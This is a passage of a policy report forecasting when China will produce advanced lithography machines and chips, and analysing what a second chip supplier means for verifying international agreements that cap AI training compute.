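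Accounting for the chance of permanent failure need not change a forecast much. Suppose a forecaster spreads the chance of success evenly over 2037 to 2044, which gives a median in mid-2040. Adding a one-in-three chance of permanent failure moves the median to early 2042. An even chance of failure moves it to the end of the range, and with any higher chance there is no median date.

The starting dates are a bigger problem. Dating China's EUV effort from 2021 instead of 2015 makes the forecast six years later. ASML's starting date is just as debatable. Low, Turner and Dean count from 1997 because commercial development began then, but they note that the underlying research goes back to the 1980s. VerWey describes a 30-year race, and using 30 years instead of 23 would give a forecast of 2045 to 2051.

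The product method avoids this dispute but requires a judgment about which ASML machine the Chinese prototype resembles. Low, Turner and Dean chose the demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 over the more complete one of 2010, because the Chinese prototype depends on foreign parts. Even that choice may be generous, since ASML shipped its demonstration machines to outside research centres, while the Chinese prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, according to a Reuters report reposted on SemiWiki. If the Chinese prototype is matched with that machine instead, the forecast for commercial 5 nm production in China becomes 2044.

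Another reader argued that China must be able to save a lot of time by skipping ASML's dead ends. The forecasters agree that it can skip many of them, but add that this doesn't necessarily make the remaining engineering easier. The product method would give 2030 only if dead ends accounted for seven to nine of the 12 to 14 years ASML needed after its demonstration machines. That is unlikely, because ASML spent most of those years refining a known design.

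A third suggestion was to assume that speed grows with the square root of the number of engineers. If China had four times as many engineers as ASML, it would move twice as fast and finish in 2031 or 2032. The speedup depends on whether Chinese teams can work on the parts side by side or must finish each step before starting the next, which Low, Turner and Dean list as an open question.

### Chinese DUV machines in late 2026

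SMEE's history is a good reason for caution. In 2002 the government assigned SMEE to build a dry DUV machine with an argon fluoride (ArF) laser, which produces the 193 nm light that immersion machines also use. SMEE fell so far short that the state had to restart the effort in 2008. Its KrF machine brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. Most of the machines it has sold since then do undemanding work in chip packaging. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a domestically built lithography machine in its fab.

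Sources disagree even about SMEE's best product, a dry ArF machine for 90 nm chips. The AI Futures Project reports a 2011 prototype and no commercial sales since. Tom's Hardware says SMEE was mass-producing the machine by May 2025. ASML sold its first machine of this type in 1998, 20 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Adding the same 20 years to SMEE's dates, as the product method does, would give 2031 counting from the prototype and 2045 counting from May 2025.

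SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023 but has never put one into a fab. In December 2025 it won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF machine that aligns layers to within 15 nm. ASML's best immersion machines align them to within 2.5 nm.

Yuliangsheng and a new state company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, have moved faster. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine in 2025. In July 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, said that Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with seven billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography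 enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five.

ASML ships about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Aishengna still imports many critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries held it to five machines. Nobody has published how fast its machines work or how well they align layers.

Some of the press took the news as a refutation of the AI Futures Project's forecast. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when China started mass production. But the mid-2030s were the forecast's central estimate, not its earliest date, and five machines on trial are not large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. Low, Turner and Dean had already expected an immersion machine in 2027, similar to the NXT:1950i that ASML first shipped in 2009.

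Aishengna's machine may be the equivalent of ASML's NXT:1950i, arriving a year earlier than forecast. ASML took six years to get from the NXT:1950i to a 7 nm-capable machine, and TSMC's 7 nm chips came nine years after the NXT:1950i. Counting from 2026, the same intervals give 2032 for the machine and 2035 for the chips, each a year sooner than the earlier forecast. Aishengna's machine can reportedly reach 7 nm already with multipatterning. If SMIC confirms that on production wafers with ordinary yields, the forecast for DUV will have been several years too late.

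### The EUV prototype and its light

China completed a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, built partly with components from old ASML machines, Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinates the programme, which Tom's Hardware puts at more than 3,000 researchers. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but people in the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

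The light source is still weak. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 W, compared with roughly 600 W in ASML's production machines. Another group, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, turns 3.4 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, short of the roughly 5.5 percent it needs.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a third EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company makes 90 percent of it from Chinese parts and is three to five years from mass production. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) quotes the company's specifications for what is probably the same model: a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. ASML's sources produced about 10 W in 2010 and 250 W in 2017. On power alone,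 Langdao is about 16 years behind, close to the lag of 17 to 19 years that the product method assumes. But unlike the source Langdao exhibited, ASML's 10 W source was part of a complete machine that a customer had bought.

Experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Two of them gave political reasons for China showing prototypes so early. Ahn Jin-ho suspected that China wants to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said that state-funded projects have to show results and that publicity attracts new money.

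### What other forecasters count as success

Other forecasts of Chinese EUV range from 2027 to the 2040s. Much of the spread arises because forecasters define success differently.

| Forecast | Made | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) | Aug. 2025 | a "fully functional" EUV machine | median November 2027 |
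| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| RAND crowd | late 2024 | an EUV machine that prints 90 wafers an hour, not a prototype | 45% before 2030 |
| UBS | Sept. 2026 | EUV machines | unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | large-scale 5 nm production | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | Sept. 2026 | immersion DUV machines in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
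| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV | 2032–2038 |

Patel's forecast is compatible with the AI Futures Project's, though it sounds much bolder. ASML had machines that could be called "pre-commercial" for 13 years. If China matches ASML's 2010 machine in 2030 and then needs the same ten years to reach commercial 5 nm production, it will get there in 2040.

The Metaculus question has a similar weakness, because one working prototype might settle it. Only 27 people had answered. They gave a 25% chance that it would resolve before 16 September 2025, which was then a few weeks away, so many of the answers were probably old.

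TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) summarises estimates from the bank UBS, which are based partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. UBS places China where ASML was in about 2004, some 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production. Adding 15 years to 2026 has China reaching the same point in 2041, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. UBS's DUV forecast is for when China will produce immersion machines in volume, and a factory can use such machines to make 28 nm chips long before it can use them to make 7 nm chips. This helps explain why the two DUV forecasts seem to disagree by several years.

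In its 2021 survey, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. This is the hardest test, because a machine can meet a state's needs for years even if no one abroad wants to buy it.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that he gave the same figure in November 2026. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss puts the EUV gap at about 15 years. If these lags refer to machines and stay constant, China would make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines between 2030 and 2035, earlier than the AI Futures Project expects. If Fouquet means chips, his figure is about twice SMIC's measured lag of five to seven years. He also has a commercial interest, since he argues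 that selling China older machines protects the West's lead better than cutting China off.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) is one of the few forecasts precise enough to score. Forecasters collectively gave a 37 percent chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion machine capable of 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's best, before 1 January 2026. Research machines and prototypes did not count. No Chinese machine is known to have met that standard by the deadline, when Yuliangsheng's was still being tested.

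A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The crowd's score is 0.37², or 0.14. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and one of 10 percent would have scored 0.01. The crowd was too hopeful, but an event with a 37 percent chance fails to happen 63 percent of the time, so one result is weak evidence about the crowd's judgement. The crowd also had no score to compete for, because RAND had announced in advance that it would not grade the answers.

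RAND had a panel of experts discuss the same issues in a workshop. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026) summarises RAND's comparison, published in May, and reports that the experts were slightly more accurate. Only the first of the two deadlines, 2026 and 2030, had passed by then, so this is weak evidence for preferring experts. A better test will be the crowd's forecast of a 45 percent chance that a Chinese organization will produce EUV machines, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). That forecast already looks high, because three years before the deadline the only known prototype has yet to print anything.

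Press claims have been less accurate. In March 2025, TechPowerUp's *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* reported that Huawei would begin trial production of an EUV machine in the third quarter of that year and mass production in 2026. Neither has happened. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of Chinese 5 nm capability also circulated for years and proved false. The Financial Times's sources on immersion DUV were more accurate. In 2025 they said mass production could begin as early as 2027, and Aishengna started low-volume production in 2026.

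China's chip industry met the government's fixed target for 2020 but missed its goal of gaining on the leaders. The State Council's 2014 outline for the industry called for volume production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020, and SMIC achieved this in 2019. The outline also expected the gap with the leaders to narrow gradually, but SMIC's lag behind TSMC stayed at four years.

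## How far behind a chipmaker can be and still matter for agreements on AI

Most proposals for international limits on AI cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that six would track chip production. Tracking looks feasible because few plants are involved. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into an AI chip.

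The proposals differ in how long they need this concentration to last. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nm or below. He expected other countries to notice any new plant by watching the supply of lithography machines. That works only until a country builds its own machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated "in the coming years" and think nobody could build a secret plant for leading AI chips today. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, might have to last for decades. Its drafters think it would work if governments adopted it now, but warn that delay makes a less concentrated supply chain more likely. Barnett is more optimistic that chipmaking will stay concentrated, because new manufacturing processes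 have historically taken decades to mature, and wants governments to keep it that way.

A second supplier endangers such an agreement only if inspectors cannot reach it or its government might withdraw. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could visit SMIC's plants as well as TSMC's, and China and the United States would be the first members of the governing council.

### Enough chips, long before parity

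The limit determines how good that chipmaker has to be. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The table scales this up to the strict limit in each proposal that sets one. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, is about half as fast.

| Limit on one training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 100 days | Ascend 950s needed |
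|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 120 | 230 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 120,000 | 230,000 |

A follower passes four thresholds, and each matters to a different kind of agreement:

1. **Working sample.** This is mainly a warning, although a pilot line that turned out a few hundred chips could already break a limit of 10²⁴.
2. **First commercial chip.** Customers can order thousands. A limit of 10²⁵ depends on this threshold, as does any agreement on the scale that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider, which is thousands of chips running for months.
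3. **Large volume.** The follower makes hundreds of thousands of chips a year, enough to break a limit of 10²⁷.
4. **Parity.** Matching the leader matters for an agreement meant to preserve a balance of power, but none of the limits in the table depends on it.

At the lowest limit, a cheater hardly needs a new chipmaker, because chips that already exist could be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million AI chips made so far have no traceable owner. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock shrinks unless someone replaces the chips that fail. A new supplier therefore matters most to agreements with high limits and to those meant to last.

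Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a follower needs. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A follower that makes 1 percent of the chips it needs and doubles its output annually would have enough after 6.6 years. If its need also shrank threefold each year, it would have enough after 2.6 years. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly for this reason.

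### Making up for worse chips with more wafers

The capacity a chipmaker adds each year is

computing capacity made per year = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × performance per chip.

The table compares Huawei's Ascend 950, made on SMIC's 7 nm-class process, with Nvidia's 2026 chips, made by TSMC. Both designs put two logic dies in each chip, so yields are per die. The die sizes and chip performance come from Epoch AI, and the number of dies per wafer allows for waste at the wafer's round edge. The 20,000 wafers a month are the most that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, allots to Ascend chips in its baseline scenario. SMIC's yield is the rough estimate from the earlier section on export controls, and TSMC's is a guess.

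| | SMIC, Ascend 950 | TSMC, Nvidia's 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 (400 mm² each) | 60 (850 mm² each) |
| Yield | 48% | 70% |
| Working chips per wafer | 34 | 21 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per year | 4.1 million | 20 million |

The leading process gives nearly five times as much computing per wafer, but a state can make up that difference by building more factories, without improving its process. If China reached its reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month and used them all for Ascend 950s, it would add about 21 million H100-equivalents a year, close to the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The chips from seven of those wafers would be enough to break the 10²⁴ limit.

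Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. If an Ascend 950 draws as much as an H100, which is also a guess, a million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips need 2 GW. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its previous generation. If that generation was at least as efficient as the H100, Rubin chips need less than 0.2 GW for the same work. The extra 1.8 GW comes to about 16 TWh a year, which is less than 0.2 percent of the electricity China generates but would be much harder for a small country to supply.

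The extra power use helps inspectors, because a state with worse chips has to hide a much bigger data centre to get the same computing power. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. On the same assumptions, a 10 MW data centre could run only 5,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, but more than 50,000 of Rubin chips.

### How many AI chips China makes

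Huawei's real output is far below what the formula gives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which the formula leaves out.

| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
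| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

An agreement that stopped smuggling would leave Huawei with only the chips that use Chinese memory, about 990,000 chips or 500,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, these could carry out four 100-day training runs at once, of 10²⁷ operations each. But the 950PR's slow memory makes it better suited to one stage of running finished models than to training. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory would be just enough for one such training run.

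Even that assumes the chips work well together. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Whether China has already passed the large-volume threshold therefore depends more on Huawei's software and memory than on SMIC's process. A large model trained entirely on Ascend 950DTs would show that China has passed it.

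Huawei's share of world output is a misleading measure for an agreement, because a limit on training depends on the number of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and found that its total computing power would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. That is a good argument that Huawei is losing the race with Nvidia, but on the same assumptions the number of chips Huawei makes rises from 800,000 to four million.

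Huawei will launch two more AI chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about memory, it could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, but Huawei would still not have caught up with Nvidia.

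### Would an agreement slow a rival or spur one?

None of the past cases involved a state that had promised not to make certain chips. Japan and South Korea ran open industrial programmes, bought machines abroad and sold their chips to American computer makers. The Soviet Union and East Germany smuggled machines, but no inspectors visited their factories.

A state that secretly broke an agreement would probably progress more slowly than any of them. It could not hire freely, call in foreign service engineers or sell its chips, and a hidden plant would have to stay small, so it would gain experience slowly and its chips would stay expensive.

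But a member might not need to work in secret. The draft treaty lets members trade advanced chips other than AI chips, and the machines for making them, among themselves. Phone processors can use the same manufacturing process as AI chips. SMIC's N+3 process, for example, appeared in a Huawei phone before it was used for the Ascend 950, an AI chip. A member could master a process openly on phone chips, withdraw from the treaty, and switch the factory to AI chips. Past open programmes are a fairly good guide to how fast such a state would progress.

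An agreement would probably slow a rival. Under the draft treaty, members could buy machines for making AI chips only if the whole council agreed, and non-members would normally get none. The council could also cap AI chip production. Untracked AI chips would have no legal buyers, so their makers would lose income and the kind of customer complaints that Nikon and Samsung learned from. Under looser export controls, SMIC's pace fell from about 1.0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

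The same rules could also lead countries to develop rival chipmakers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes withholding the most advanced chips from countries that stay out of an agreement. Such a country would have the same reason to build its own supply chain as Huawei had after it lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. Even a member might want its own chipmaking machines in case the agreement collapsed. Barnett expects some governments to stockpile chips before a ban, and governments planning that far ahead may also build factories.

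An agreement might also hold the leaders back. If it froze the leader's process, even a follower that had been falling further behind would catch up. A follower six years behind, moving at 0.8 times the leader's old pace, would take 7.5 years.

China's experience since 2019 supports both arguments. SMIC slowed, while Chinese toolmakers gained ground at home. An agreement that denied a state foreign machines would probably have the same two effects, delaying its chips at first and strengthening its toolmakers over time. The toolmakers would matter more the longer the agreement had to last. If Chinese factories could buy foreign machines freely again and went back to their old suppliers, that would suggest an agreement could weaken the incentive to build a rival supply chain by guaranteeing its members access.

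### Warning signs and how much notice they give

The most useful sign of progress is a domestically made machine processing real wafers in a chipmaker's factory. The AI Futures Project weighs this far more heavily than announcements. China has reached this stage with immersion DUV, since factories are testing Aishengna's first machines, but not with EUV.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists signs of secret chip production. Inspectors can use satellites to look for the construction of undeclared plants. At a declared plant, they can compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and check whether the plant buys more materials than its reported output requires. Purchases of lithography machines will become a weaker sign as China makes more of its own, but a plant still needs wafers, resist and masks. Ownership can also hide a plant's purpose.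 Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated chip plants whose ownership is unclear, and that together they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now.

Past cases show how long outsiders might have between a sign and a product that matters.

| Sign | What followed | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's first working 64K chip, 1983 | exports, 1984 | under a year |
| SMIC's 7 nm chip found in a mining machine, 2022 | volume production for a phone, 2023 | about a year |
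| Nikon's first stepper delivered, 1978 | commercial stepper, 1980 | 2 years |
| Soviet copy of the SN-51 finishes its pilot phase, 1965 | regular factory production, 1969 | 4 years |
| ASML's first EUV demonstration machines, 2006 | commercial chips, 2019 | 13 years |

A new chip made on machines the factory already has may give only about a year's notice. A new kind of machine gives more notice, probably several years for EUV, though a follower that copies a proven design may need fewer than 13 years. Secrecy shortens the notice. China finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, but Reuters did not report it until December.

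A year is too short to prepare the technical side of an agreement. The draft treaty cites an estimate that building secure monitoring features into chips would take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments have to develop the tools that take longest while chipmaking is still concentrated. Inspectors using built-in features would also have to trust the chip's maker, which would be difficult with a rival's supplier. Baker and colleagues describe alternatives that depend less on the manufacturer. Inspectors could attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips, though engineers still have to develop and test these. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need little new technology, so governments could start with those.
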